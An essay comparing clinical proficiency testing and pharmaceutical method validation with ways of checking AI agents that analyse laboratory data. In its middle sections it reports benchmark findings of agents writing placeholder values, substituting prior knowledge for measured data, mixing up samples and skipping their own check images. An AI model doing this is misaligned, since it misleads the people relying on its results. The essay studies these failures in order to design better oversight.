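# Proficiency testing and method validation in regulated laboratories as models for checking AI-run analyses

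## Why laboratories are tested with samples whose answer is known

Regulated laboratories show that their measurements are correct mainly through proficiency testing and method validation. In proficiency testing (PT), called external quality assessment in much of the world, an outside body sends a laboratory samples whose values the laboratory does not know and grades its results. Method validation is a planned study showing that an analytical method is fit for its stated purpose before anyone relies on it. US law requires PT of most clinical laboratories that run more than the simplest tests on patients' specimens. Drug companies validate their methods under two guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common technical rules. ICH Q2 covers the methods that check the quality of a medicine, and ICH M10 covers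 bioanalysis, the measurement of how much of a drug is in the blood of the people or animals that received it. AI systems now carry out some laboratory data analysis, and PT and method validation are an obvious place to look for ways of checking it.

All three regimes exist because a wrong result looks like a right one. Suppose a patient's blood holds 50 nanograms of a drug per millilitre and the laboratory reports 60. A doctor would question an impossible value, but 60 is plausible, and she has no second measurement to compare it with. Inspections can also miss faults in a laboratory's work. GAO's *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a Maryland hospital laboratory whose staff falsified records to hide faults in the equipment for HIV and hepatitis tests. Hundreds of patients received results that may have been wrong. State officials investigated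 a complaint there in 2002 and an accrediting body inspected in 2003, but neither found the problem.

A known-answer sample is a sample or dataset whose correct result the tester knows before anyone analyses it. The tester compares the laboratory's result with a target value, which is taken as correct, and applies an acceptance limit, which is how far a result may lie from the target and still pass. With a target of 50 and a limit of 15%, a result of 60 fails. Much of the method's appeal is that the tester can detect an error without understanding it.

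### The method, the laboratory and the run

A sample with a known answer can test a method, a laboratory or a single run. A run is a batch of samples that the laboratory analyses together and accepts or rejects as a whole. Each of the three can fail while the other two are sound. A good method gives bad results when a laboratory uses it carelessly, and a detector can drift during one run even when the laboratory is careful and the method is good.

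Under ICH Q2, analysts validate a method before routine use by testing samples of known content and measuring characteristics such as accuracy and precision. How well the method must perform depends on its context of use, meaning the specific question it is meant to answer and the importance of that answer. If the method later changes, the laboratory may have to revalidate it by repeating all or part of the study.

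Proficiency testing evaluates the laboratory as a whole, including its staff, instruments and paperwork. CDC's *Regulations for Implementing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992), a summary of the US rules, calls it a way to evaluate a laboratory's performance externally, and the laboratory must analyse the test specimens in the same way as patients' specimens. Regulators require it only three times a year, so it gives little information about performance on any particular day. Pap smears, the slides on which a trained reader looks for signs of cervical cancer, are an exception because the US test examines the individual reader. *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, a paper from professional bodies, recommends testing the laboratory instead.

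ICH M10 covers validation of the method, as Q2 does, but it also covers the method's daily use. In each run of study samples, the laboratory includes quality control (QC) samples that it has prepared itself with known concentrations, and it rejects the run if too many of them miss their targets. It also analyses a share of the real study samples a second time and compares the two results. This is called incurred sample reanalysis (ISR), where "incurred" means that the drug got into the blood because somebody took it. ISR has no target value, so it shows only whether the laboratory can reproduce its own results.

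A known-answer sample reveals more about a laboratory the more closely it resembles routine work. The matrix, which is everything in a sample other than the substance being measured, can change the reading. A drug dissolved in water, for example, may give a different signal from the same amount of the drug in blood. A test material is called commutable if it behaves in the assay as real patient samples do. It also matters whether the analyst knows that the sample is a test, as in an open test, or receives it disguised as routine work, as in a blind test. The US military ran blind tests on its drug laboratories in the 1970s. According to the National Laboratory Certification Program's *A "Personal" History of Drug Testing* (2020), a military pathology institute sent prepared urine samples each month to units in the field, which transferred them to ordinary containers and mixed them in with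 their own specimens.

That programme also had a flaw: it rewarded laboratories for detecting ever smaller amounts of a drug, and at first there was no agreed concentration above which a specimen counted as positive. Laboratories came to take pride in finding the faintest trace, and false positives followed. The military eventually set cutoffs. A known-answer test can make a laboratory's results worse if its designers score the wrong thing.

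### Where the rules came from

Proficiency testing began as a voluntary exercise among pathologists. According to *Seventy-five years of service*, a history of the College of American Pathologists' programme, F. William Sunderman and a group of Pennsylvania colleagues surveyed laboratories across the state in 1946 to see how accurately they made some common chemical measurements. By 1949 a national version reached 650 participants, about 500 of whom returned results. The samples were simple solutions, such as glucose in water and cholesterol in chloroform, each at two strengths.

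Federal rules in the 1960s required some laboratories to take proficiency tests but set no common pass mark. Congress held hearings on laboratory quality in the spring and summer of 1988. They focused on Pap smears because a slide that the reader wrongly clears produces the same reassuring report as a healthy one. A year-long *Wall Street Journal* investigation had set off much of the concern. The Virginia General Assembly's *Clinical Laboratory Testing* (1989) records that Virginians learned from the coverage that no state law regulated the private laboratories reading their smears. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that witnesses in Washington described overworked, unqualified staff and inaccurate results with fatal consequences.

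The actual error rate is harder to establish. The most widely repeated figure, that Pap tests missed cancer or abnormal cells 20 to 40 percent of the time, was a newspaper's allegation. The Heritage Foundation's *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs*, which argues for deregulation, calls the newspaper's articles naive and sometimes sensational. The evidence about oversight is stronger. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Quality Assurance and Disciplinary Action for Independent Clinical Laboratories* (1989), a federal inspection that gathered its data before the new law passed, found no national standard for scoring proficiency tests. The minimum passing requirement therefore varied between states, and regulators had no consistent way to measure the error rate. Over three years, only 22 laboratories had lost Medicare approval in a specialty because of poor proficiency testing results.

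Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in October 1988. The law called for uniform proficiency testing (PT) criteria and a common grading system, required laboratories to treat PT samples as they treat ordinary ones, and extended federal oversight to nearly every laboratory that tests human specimens for medical purposes. According to CDC's *CLIA Proficiency Testing Final Rule*, a revised list of substances and revised criteria for acceptable performance took effect in July 2024.

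The bioanalytical rules began with a conference near Washington in December 1990, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), its Canadian counterpart and several scientific associations discussed how to validate methods for measuring drug concentrations. Companies that want to sell a generic drug rely on these measurements because they usually have to show bioequivalence, meaning that their product delivers the drug into the bloodstream as the original does. The conference report, *Analytical methods validation*, was meant to supply guiding principles. The evidence that drug-concentration data had been doubtful before then is thinner than the evidence on Pap smears. It is mostly indirect, in that the quality of the data companies submitted to regulators improved after the report appeared. FDA issued formal guidance in 2001, and other regulators wrote their own. *AAPS Workshop Report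 on ICH M10* (Booth, Vazvaei and colleagues, 2019) describes how the differences between these documents became a burden on companies that filed in several countries. M10 is the attempt to replace them with a single text. ICH Q2, first issued in the 1990s, grew out of a similar effort to harmonise quality control of medicines.

### What an AI-run analysis is in 2026

An AI pipeline is an AI model together with its instructions, software tools and data, set up to carry out an analysis and report a result. The model is often an agent, meaning it can call tools and choose its next step based on what they return.

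In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected an AI agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, to a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC–MS) instrument in Toronto. LC–MS separates the substances in a sample, then identifies and measures them by the mass of their ions. The agent had to find which of six oxidant systems, each tested at four strengths, produced the most azo compound, the coupled product of an orange dye precursor. People prepared the 28 small reactions (24 test conditions and four controls). The agent chose the order of measurement, extracted the peaks through software tools, interpreted them, flagged two reactions as probable failed transfers and ranked the oxidants. During one stretch of almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, it submitted 13 reactions for measurement and analysed 16 results.

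The software around the agent refused or deferred 12 of its 465 tool calls because of permission, duplication or a busy instrument. None of those refusals concerned whether a peak area was right. To check the numbers, the researchers integrated the same data separately in the instrument maker's software. For the best conditions of three middling oxidant systems, the agent had put the yield at 6.8–8.2% of the winner's, and the maker's software gave 7.4–8.2%. Three chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the product. The team then synthesised the pure compound, in effect a known-answer sample, and confirmed that it gave the same signals.

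Pipelines differ in how much the reported number depends on the model's judgement. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026), a fixed script did all the calculation. When the script failed on 20 of 203 spectra, the agent recovered 16 by adjusting the script's settings within set bounds and returned no value for the other four. *Egent* (2025), a pipeline that measures absorption lines in spectra, relied more on the model. Of 4,702 lines, 21.4% passed without GPT-5's help and 59.4% passed only after it had looked at the fit. Drug laboratories are also moving towards greater reliance on AI. Long Yuan, a director at Biogen, told PharmTech (2025) that AI can find and integrate peaks automatically and generate the concentration data.

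### A study of 3,000 blood samples

In a hypothetical drug study, a laboratory analyses 3,000 blood samples in 60 runs of 50. Laboratory staff receive the blood, extract the drug and load the mass spectrometer. An AI agent takes the instrument's raw output, measures the peaks, fits the calibration curve and reports the drug concentrations.

The raw output for one sample is a trace of signal against time, on which the drug appears as a peak. The area under the peak grows with the amount of drug. Because some drug is lost on the way through the chemistry, staff add to every sample the same amount of a closely similar compound, the internal standard, and the agent works with a ratio:

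R = (area of drug peak) / (area of internal standard peak)

Besides the 50 study samples and the QC samples, each run contains calibration standards, which are blood samples to which staff have added known amounts of the drug. The agent fits a line to the standards, R = a + bC, where C is the concentration. It then solves for C to get the concentration of each unknown sample, C = (R − a)/b. If a is 0 and b is 0.02, a ratio R of 1.00 means 50 nanograms per millilitre.

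If the agent places the edge of a peak slightly too far out and includes a small neighbouring bump that adds 20% to the area, the ratio becomes 1.20 and the agent reports 60. If the calibration standards contain the same bump in the same proportion, b rises to 0.024 and the mistake cancels, so the answer is 50 again. If the bump comes from a breakdown product that forms only in a patient's body, the standards don't contain it and the mistake remains. If the agent instead makes a mistake in the curve by discarding a standard it should have kept, and b comes out 10% too high, all 50 results in that run are about 9% low.

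### Why the errors can pass unnoticed

None of those mistakes would stop the software or leave a gap in the table. Benchmark studies of AI agents in other sciences suggest this is the usual pattern. In *OmicsBench* (2026), a set of long bioinformatics tasks, agents running on every model tested failed mostly through errors in carrying out the analysis, and much less often by not delivering an answer. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, gave an agent system eighteen astrophysics tasks and found that, even when it had the right documentation, its main failure was code that ran properly but produced believable, inaccurate numbers. Their comparison model, GPT-4o-mini, is old, so the study's success rates mean little for current systems, but current systems still fail in this way.

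*BIABench* (2026) tests agents on microscope images. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, had to count bright spots in cell nuclei. It put the experimental conditions in the right order, but its counts were too low by a factor of thirty, averaging 1.2 spots per normal nucleus against 36 in the reference. The equivalent in the drug study would be a concentration curve that rises and falls at the right hours but is the wrong height throughout. A reviewer who looked only at the curve's shape would pass it. In another run, the agent merged neighbouring nuclei and counted an eighth of the true number. It had produced 27 check images that would have shown the error but never opened them.

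Other errors in this literature carry over just as easily. The failure categories in *BixBench3* (2026) include mixing up samples, analysing fewer samples than the task specified, and writing placeholder values where a calculation had failed. In a drug study, mixing up samples would give one volunteer another's result, and both numbers would look ordinary. *OmicsBench* also reports that agents substituted prior knowledge for the data in 3 to 15% of the failures that could be grouped, depending on the model. I think this is the worst of these errors for drug concentrations, because values filled in from what the literature predicts will always look plausible.

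These studies did not measure how often an agent would make such errors with blood samples. Their tasks are varied and often hard, while peak measurement is repetitive and every run includes calibration standards. Human analysts also misplace peak edges and mix up samples. But the *BIABench* researchers could detect the thirtyfold discrepancy only because they had a reference count. The 3,000 blood samples have no such reference, so the agent's table of concentrations is the only record of what was in them, unless somebody has included samples whose concentration they already know.

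## The case for outside proficiency testing, as in clinical laboratories

The CLIA rules for proficiency testing are in Part 493 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* has the current text. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare health programme, enforces them.

### Who takes part

A laboratory covered by the PT requirement must enrol in a programme approved by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for each specialty in which it works, such as chemistry or haematology. It must stay with a programme for a year before switching. CMS and CDC (2022) put the number of covered laboratories at about 36,000 in the rule that last revised the system. Forensic laboratories are exempt, as are research laboratories that don't report results for the care of individual patients. A laboratory that only measures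 drug levels for a trial, like the one with the 3,000 blood samples, would usually be exempt too.

Only a private nonprofit organisation or a federal or state body (or its agent) may run a programme, so a company that sells analysers can't grade its own customers. The same restriction applies to any contractor that helps set the target values. A programme seeking renewed approval needs at least ten participating laboratories for each test. Samples must be uniform and stable, and should mimic patients' specimens where possible.

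For most tests the programme sends five samples three times a year, usually by post. A hospital laboratory therefore has its glucose measurements checked on fifteen samples a year, regardless of how many patients it tests. In chemistry the samples must cover the range of values that doctors expect to see in patients.

### How the programme decides what is correct

For a test that gives a number, a programme can set the target value in several ways. It can use a reference method, which is a more exacting procedure than routine laboratories use. It can use the mean of all participants' results after removing those more than three standard deviations from the original mean. If no reference method exists, it can use the mean of a peer group, the laboratories that work with similar instruments, methods or reagents. If the peer group has fewer than ten members, the programme normally uses the mean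 of all participants instead.

Programmes are not allowed to define a peer group by reagent lot (the batch of chemicals used). If they did, laboratories that had all bought a faulty batch would set the target for one another, and their shared error would pass as the right answer. Sites that share an AI model raise a similar problem, which is one of the objections to these regimes.

The programme grades tests with a yes-or-no answer, such as an HIV test, by agreement. The accepted answer is one shared by at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories (those with a clean PT record of at least a year) or by at least 80% of all participants. The programme must try both groups before it leaves a sample ungraded. When a sample goes ungraded, the laboratory must verify its accuracy on that test by other means.

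Proficiency testing can compare a laboratory's results with those of a reference method, which shows whether they are right, or with other participants' results, which shows whether the laboratories agree.

### Grading one event

The acceptance limit for glucose is 8% of the target or 6 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), whichever is greater. The fixed limit therefore applies to targets below 75 mg/dL, and the percentage applies above that. The results in this table are invented, but the limits are current.

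| Sample | Target (mg/dL) | Acceptable range | Reported | Difference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 42–54 | 53 | +5 | pass |
| 2 | 95 | 87.4–102.6 | 99 | +4 | pass |
| 3 | 140 | 128.8–151.2 | 149 | +9 | pass |
| 4 | 220 | 202.4–237.6 | 239 | +19 | fail |
| 5 | 310 | 285.2–334.8 | 331 | +21 | pass |

The score is the percentage of results that are acceptable, here 4/5 × 100 = 80%. The pass mark for most tests is 80%, so this laboratory passes. However, all five of its results are too high, by about 7% on average. This pattern doesn't affect the score, which depends only on whether each result fell inside its range, but a careful laboratory director would look into it.

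Some tests have no such margin. For blood group typing the pass mark is 100%, and one wrong answer fails the event.

The 1992 rules allowed an error of up to 10% for glucose, so this laboratory would have passed sample 4 and earned a perfect score. The limit for potassium was ±0.5 millimoles per litre and is now ±0.3, so a reading of 4.4 against a target of 4.0 used to pass and now fails. Haemoglobin A1c, the standard blood test for monitoring diabetes, had no federal PT requirement because laboratories didn't routinely run it before 1992. It now has a limit of ±8%.

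CMS and CDC tightened the limits because instruments had become more accurate and precise. PT programmes volunteered to simulate the proposed limits on real PT data before the agencies settled on them. The agencies stress that the limits are for scoring PT and that laboratories shouldn't adopt them as their own performance standard. They proposed the changes in February 2019 and published the final rule in July 2022, a delay they attributed partly to the pandemic. Programmes have graded by the new limits since January 2025, about six months after the limits took legal effect.

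### What follows a failure

A score below the pass mark makes the event "unsatisfactory". The laboratory then has to find and correct the problem, with staff training and technical help as needed, and keep a record of these steps for two years. A laboratory that returns its results late scores zero. A laboratory that skips an event also scores zero, unless it had suspended patient testing at the time and meets some further conditions.

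Two unsatisfactory events in a row, or two out of three, make the laboratory's performance "unsuccessful", and CMS can then impose sanctions. The first time, it may require only training or technical assistance, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory can't show that it has taken steps to correct the problem, or its record is already poor. CMS can instead limit or suspend the laboratory's certificate, stop its Medicare payments or fine it. Before adjustment for inflation, the fines run from $50 to $3,000 for each day or violation, and from $3,050 to $10,000 where patients are in immediate danger. A laboratory that loses its certification for a test this way must wait at least six months and pass two events in a row before CMS will consider restoring it.

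These rules tolerate occasional failure. A laboratory that failed every third event would never count as unsuccessful, because any three consecutive events would include only one failure. (How often a poor laboratory gets through is a question for the discussion of costs.)

### The handling rules

The regulation also requires the staff who normally do the test to run the PT samples among the regular patient work, by the usual method and the usual number of times. If a laboratory measures a patient's glucose once, it may not measure the PT sample three times and report the average. The analyst and the laboratory director sign a statement that they followed this rule. The tests are still not blind, because the staff know which vials came from the programme.

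Laboratories, including branches of the same company, may not discuss proficiency testing (PT) samples with one another until the deadline for results has passed. A laboratory also may not send a PT sample elsewhere for a test that it is certified to do itself. Many laboratories routinely send patient samples with surprising results to a second laboratory for confirmation, but with a PT sample they must stop before that step. Any laboratory that receives another's PT sample must tell CMS.

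The penalty for sending samples out depends on what the laboratory did with them:

- If it intentionally sent samples away and reported the other laboratory's answers as its own, CMS revokes its certificate for at least a year. The owner and operator may not own or run a certified laboratory during that time. The same applies to a repeat offence.
- If it obtained the other laboratory's results before the deadline but didn't report them, CMS suspends or limits its certificate for less than a year, fines it and orders staff training.
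- If no results came back before the deadline, the laboratory faces a fine and compulsory training.

A first offence counts as improper but not intentional if it consisted only of confirmatory testing done exactly as the laboratory's written procedures require for patients. The laboratory then avoids revocation. This graded scheme dates from 2014 and follows a 2012 Act of Congress on the subject.

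Laboratories can also game PT without sending samples to another laboratory. CMS and CDC report that, while reviewing PT programmes for reapproval, they found some laboratories deciding whether to take part in an event based on how the programme wanted results reported. The problem arose in microbiology, where one laboratory may report only that bacteria are present and another may name the species. The 2022 rule requires laboratories to identify organisms in PT samples to the most detailed level they report for patients.

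### The duties beside proficiency testing

PT is one of several checks that clinical laboratories must carry out. Before a laboratory reports patient results from a new commercial test, it must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of values the test can report. If it has modified the test or developed its own, it must establish those figures itself, along with the test's sensitivity and the substances that interfere with it. Each day that it runs patients' specimens on a test that gives a numerical result, it must normally run two control materials of different concentrations. For tests that aren't on the federal PT list, the laboratory must verify accuracy at least twice a year.

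### The proposal to extend it to AI

The best-developed argument for extending this regime to AI comes from the Association for Diagnostics and Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a professional society for laboratory scientists. Its position statement, *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*, calls on Congress to amend CLIA to cover AI explicitly, and on laboratories to monitor their AI systems continuously, much as they do in routine quality control and proficiency testing. In a policy brief published in July, *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, Clarke, Bunch and colleagues (2026) go further and recommend outside assessment programmes for healthcare AI, modelled on proficiency testing and developed jointly by professional societies, regulators and accrediting organisations.

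Their argument starts from the variation in AI performance between sites. Two laboratories using different methods can get different numbers for the same substance, even when each method is accurate in its own terms, so a model trained on one laboratory's numbers may give wrong results on the other's. Performance can also change over time, and ADLM points out that this can happen even to an unchanged model, because instruments and patient populations change. A single test at the maker's own site would miss both effects, but an outside body that sends the same samples to many sites several times a year might catch them.

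PT also suits proprietary models because the grader needs only the reported result. Clarke and colleagues observe that healthcare organisations may know little about such a model's training data, its limitations or what its maker has changed since release. They also argue that clinical laboratories already have the staff, records and habits that such oversight requires, so policymakers should build on these rather than start afresh.

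I find the argument from variation between sites the most persuasive, because it identifies an error that the maker's own testing can't reveal. The argument from existing institutions is weaker. ADLM's members work in laboratories, and the brief proposes that laboratories have a central role in governing AI and that payment systems cover the work. More importantly, neither document reports a trial in which outside testing caught errors in an AI system. The brief says in its discussion of governance that PT-like mechanisms "may prove valuable", but its list of recommendations says they should be established. That recommendation is two sentences long and doesn't specify a number of samples, a pass mark or a penalty.

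ADLM's position statement covers tools that predict or classify from laboratory data, and it explicitly excludes generative AI, which produces text, code and other output. An agent that chooses peak edges and fits calibration curves would normally run on generative AI, so the statement would not normally cover it. Clarke and colleagues do not exclude generative AI, but they mostly have in mind systems that advise clinicians.

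Existing rules may already provide some outside checking of AI that helps produce laboratory results. The regulation defines a test system broadly, as the instructions, equipment and supplies needed to perform a test and generate results, and it requires laboratories to run PT samples by their routine method. Suppose a hospital laboratory measures vancomycin, an antibiotic whose blood level doctors monitor, and an AI pipeline reads the peaks. On my reading of the regulation, the pipeline would have to read the peaks for the PT samples too, and an error large enough to breach the limit would count against the laboratory. CLIA doesn't mention AI, as ADLM points out, but the grading doesn't depend on who or what produced the number. The more obvious gap is in software that turns finished laboratory results into something else, such as a risk score, which the federal PT list doesn't cover.

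### What a scheme would look like for the drug study

No federal proficiency testing programme would cover the 3,000 blood samples, because the study is research and the drug isn't on the list. I devised the scheme below by applying the CLIA rules, to show what they would involve.

Under CLIA, the laboratory enrols in proficiency testing, even when hundreds of laboratories use the same analyser. By analogy, the site that runs the AI pipeline would enrol, not the company that made the model. Two sites with the same model can give it different instructions and use different peak-finding software, and so report different concentrations. Testing the maker would be cheaper, but it would only show how the model performs in the maker's set-up. Research benchmarks such as *BIABench* have a similar limit, since they test agents in a set-up the researchers chose.

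The drawback is that a site can't repair a faulty model. CLIA partly addresses the equivalent problem with analysers by requiring each PT programme to report to HHS every year on any newly discovered source of variation in kits, instruments or methods that affects its ability to evaluate laboratories. An AI programme could do the same when sites that share a model fail together, and send the report to the model's maker and the maker's other customers.

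To test the agent alone, the programme could send each site the instrument's raw output as data files. If it posted vials of blood, as PT programmes do now, a wrong answer might come from the chemistry, the mass spectrometer or the agent, and the grade wouldn't show which. With data files, every site would get the same data, and nothing would spoil in the post. The programme could also use a common drug, so it wouldn't need ten laboratories that measure the experimental one. Any site whose pipeline reads this kind of data could take part. The drawback is that the test would involve a different drug from the one in the study, and perhaps a different instrument.

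The programme would make the files by adding weighed amounts of the drug to blank blood and running the samples with a set of calibration standards. It would also add the drug's breakdown product to some samples, because the agent in the earlier example counted that product as part of the drug's peak.

An independent nonprofit or public body would hold the answers to the test files, as under CLIA. If the AI model runs on its maker's computers, the site sends the test file to the maker whenever it uses the pipeline, so the maker would see the questions, though not the answers. The programme would need new files for each event, and it would be unwise to publish old ones with their answers, since a later model might learn them in training.

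Suppose the programme sends five samples and allows an error of up to 15%, the percentage also used in the CLIA limits for vancomycin and several other drugs. The samples at 50 and 200 nanograms per millilitre contain the breakdown product. The table shows what the agent would report if it repeated that mistake (making the peak 20% too large), fitted a calibration line 10% too steep, or did both.

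| Target (ng/mL) | Peak mistake only | Calibration mistake only | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 45.5 | 54.5 |
| 200 | 240.0 | 181.8 | 218.2 |
| 400 | 400.0 | 363.6 | 363.6 |
| Score at ±15% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Score at ±8% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

With a 15% limit, the programme catches the peak mistake but misses the calibration mistake. An agent that makes both mistakes gets a perfect score because the errors partly cancel. With an 8% limit, the programme catches all three cases.

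The tighter limit is more reasonable for data files than it would be for blood. An acceptance limit for vials must allow for small differences in pipetting and between instruments, but every site that receives the same file starts from the same measurements, so any spread in the answers comes from the analysis. The limit for files still needs some room because the recorded signal will differ slightly from what the weighed amount predicts. The programme could reduce the room needed by having several experts analyse the file by hand and using their result as the target, after checking it against the weighed amount.

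The agent would process the test file with its usual instructions, tools, model version and human review. If it analyses each study run once, it must analyse the test file once, and the site may not run it ten times and submit the most plausible answer. Agents at different sites could not exchange messages or share a memory that covers the testing event. The ban on sending samples elsewhere would need rewriting, because a pipeline that uses a hosted model sends all its data elsewhere. It could instead allow the outside services the site uses for every study run and forbid any others. Compliance might be easier to verify than in a clinical laboratory, since a complete log of the agent's tool calls would show whether it treated the test file differently.

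One CLIA rule would work badly for AI. Proficiency testing covers only a laboratory's main method at the time of the event. A site might send easy peaks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, and would then need testing on only one of them. An AI programme should grade every route that study data can take.

After one unsatisfactory testing event, the site would look for the cause and correct it. It would also have to decide what to do about the study runs the agent had analysed since it last passed. A clinical laboratory may no longer have the blood it tested, but the site still has the raw output of every study run and can analyse it again by another method.

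An agent that failed two out of three events would have to stop reporting concentrations until it passed two in a row. CLIA's six-month minimum suspension seems unnecessarily long when a programme can issue a new test file in a day. Three events a year also seem too few, because a study of 60 runs might begin and end between two of them.

The sanctions are harder to copy. CMS can enforce its rules because a clinical laboratory needs a certificate to operate and often needs Medicare's money. A site that analyses drug-study data needs neither for that work, so the pressure would have to come from the drug company that commissioned the analysis, or from a regulator that refused concentrations from a pipeline that had failed proficiency testing.

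## The case for validating the method before use, as in drug quality control

A drug company must validate a method before using it to decide whether a batch of medicine can go on sale, whereas proficiency testing grades a laboratory that is already reporting results. The international rules for validation are in ICH's *Validation of Analytical Procedures*, better known as Q2(R2), which its member regulators adopted in November 2023. This revision extended the original text to newer kinds of analysis, and its passages on methods that rest on a statistical model matter most for AI.

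The guideline applies to the tests a company runs to release a drug and to check how it keeps in storage. The company designs and carries out the validation study itself, then submits the data with its application for approval. Unlike in proficiency testing, no outside body supplies the samples or holds the answers.

### What the laboratory has to show

Before the study starts, the laboratory writes a protocol that states the purpose of the method, the characteristics it will measure and the acceptance criterion for each. ICH recommends how many measurements to make but sets no general limit on the size of the error, because the performance a method needs depends on its purpose. Writing the criteria first stops a laboratory from finding an error of 4% and then setting the limit at 5%.

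To test a tablet that should contain 100 milligrams of a drug, a laboratory dissolves it and separates the ingredients by liquid chromatography. The drug then appears as a peak, as it did in the blood samples.

The laboratory has to show the method's specificity, meaning that nothing else in the tablet changes the result. It can add likely impurities and confirm that the result stays the same, or measure the same samples by a second method that works on a different principle. If the method will monitor tablets in storage, the study also needs samples that contain the drug's breakdown products, which the laboratory can make by stressing the tablets.

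The range is the interval over which the method performs well enough. For the content of a tablet, it usually runs from 80% to 120% of the declared amount, here 80 to 120 milligrams. To show that the signal rises in a straight line with the amount of drug, the laboratory measures at least five concentrations. It reports the slope, the intercept and a correlation coefficient. It should also examine how far each point lies from the line, because a pattern in those distances can reveal a curve even when the correlation is high.

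A laboratory that looks for traces of an impurity also needs to know how little it can measure. The detection limit (DL) is the smallest amount that the method can detect, and the quantitation limit (QL) is the smallest that it can measure with suitable accuracy and precision. One way to estimate them is:

DL = 3.3σ / S

QL = 10σ / S

Here σ is the standard deviation of the signal, which the laboratory can measure on blank samples. S is the slope of the calibration curve, or how much the signal rises for each unit of concentration. The calibration line in the drug study had a slope of 0.02 per nanogram per millilitre. If the signal from blank blood had a standard deviation of 0.002, the detection limit would be 0.33 nanograms per millilitre and the quantitation limit 1.0. The laboratory would then have to confirm the quantitation limit on samples near that concentration.

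Accuracy is how close the results come to the true value. The laboratory adds known amounts of the drug to a mixture of the tablet's other ingredients and calculates the recovery, which is the percentage of the added amount that the method measures. ICH suggests three concentrations with three determinations each, and each determination must repeat the full procedure.

Precision is how closely repeated results agree with one another. Repeatability is precision under the same conditions over a short time. Testing it requires at least nine determinations across the range, such as three at each of three concentrations, or at least six at 100% of the test concentration. Intermediate precision covers variation within one laboratory, for example between days, analysts and instruments. The laboratory may vary several of these at once. Reproducibility, the agreement between laboratories, usually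 does not need to be tested for a regulatory submission.

Robustness is a method's ability to withstand small changes in the procedure itself, such as in flow rate or temperature. Laboratories normally test it while developing the method.

### A worked accuracy and repeatability study

In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory adds 80, 100 or 120 milligrams of the drug to the other tablet ingredients and carries out the whole procedure three times at each level.

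| Drug added (mg) | Recovery in each determination (%) |
|---|---|
| 80 | 99.1, 100.3, 99.6 |
| 100 | 100.8, 99.4, 100.2 |
| 120 | 98.9, 100.1, 99.9 |

The protocol requires the 95% confidence interval for the mean recovery to lie between 98% and 102%. The relative standard deviation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) must be no more than 1.0%, including its confidence interval.

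The mean of the nine recoveries is 99.8% and their standard deviation, s, is 0.61. Treating the nine as one group, which assumes that recovery doesn't depend on the amount added, the interval for the mean is:

mean ± t × s / √n = 99.8 ± 2.306 × 0.61 / 3 = 99.8 ± 0.5

The factor t allows for the small number of results and equals 2.306 for nine. The interval runs from 99.3% to 100.3%, so the method easily meets the accuracy criterion.

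Repeatability is less clear. The relative standard deviation is 0.61%, well under the limit, but nine results give only a rough estimate of the scatter. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41% to 1.18%, and its upper end is over the limit. ICH recommends that the observed interval be compatible with the criterion unless the company can justify the difference, so this laboratory would have to provide a justification or collect more data. Fifteen determinations with the same scatter would lower the upper end to 0.97%.

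### Methods that rest on a statistical model

Some methods, such as near-infrared analysis, record a spectrum across many wavelengths instead of a single peak. The instrument shines light on a tablet, and a statistical model calculates the tablet's drug content from the spectrum. ICH calls such methods multivariate because the model uses more than one input variable.

The laboratory fits the model to a calibration set. It then uses internal test data, which may be parts of the calibration set held back in rotation, to adjust the model and choose the best version. Finally, it judges the finished model on a validation set of independent samples that it did not use for calibration.

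Each sample also needs a reference value to compare with the model's output. This value typically comes from a method the laboratory has already validated, such as chromatography. That method should perform at least as well as the laboratory expects the model to. If it were less accurate than the model, the laboratory could learn little about the model from a disagreement between them.

The usual measure of the model's error is the root mean square error:

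RMSE = √( Σ(predicted value − reference value)² / n )

This gives the error of calibration (RMSEC) on the calibration samples and the error of prediction (RMSEP) on the independent samples. If the two are comparable and the calibration error is acceptable, ICH treats the model as accurate enough. If the calibration error were 0.9% of the tablet's content, for example, a prediction error of 1.0% would be reassuring, but one of 3.5% would suggest that the model had fitted quirks of its calibration samples that other tablets don't share.

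ICH requires independent validation samples but allows them to come from the same batch as the calibration samples, so a model could pass on tablets very like those it was fitted to and still fail on the next batch. ICH's example for near-infrared analysis partly addresses this by recommending that the data include tablets that vary in water content, hardness and position in the holder. ICH also warns there that the measurement is sensitive to differences outside that variation.

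### What Q14 adds

A companion guideline, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) edition of *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023), covers how companies develop a method and maintain it afterwards. It took effect in the European Union in June 2024.

Q14 introduces the analytical target profile, an optional description of what a company needs to measure and how well, which the company can write before choosing a technology. Such a profile would suit a laboratory deciding whether to use an AI agent, because the laboratory could apply the same requirement to the agent, a fixed script and a human analyst.

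The guideline also describes the system suitability test, a check on one or more prepared materials that shows whether the whole measuring system is working when the laboratory uses it. For methods based on a model, EMA recommends further checks in routine use. Software can test whether each new sample falls within the variation the model covers, and the laboratory should compare the model's predictions with reference values periodically and after events such as unexpected changes in the manufacturing process.

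Q14's detailed advice covers a classical family of models with relatively few adjustable parameters. It says that machine learning, such as neural networks, "could use similar principles" but doesn't discuss how.

### Why validation might suit an AI pipeline

Under the multivariate rules, drug regulators already accept results from a fitted model if it performs well on independent samples with trustworthy reference values. Like proficiency testing, this approach would work for an AI pipeline even if the site knew little about the model's internals.

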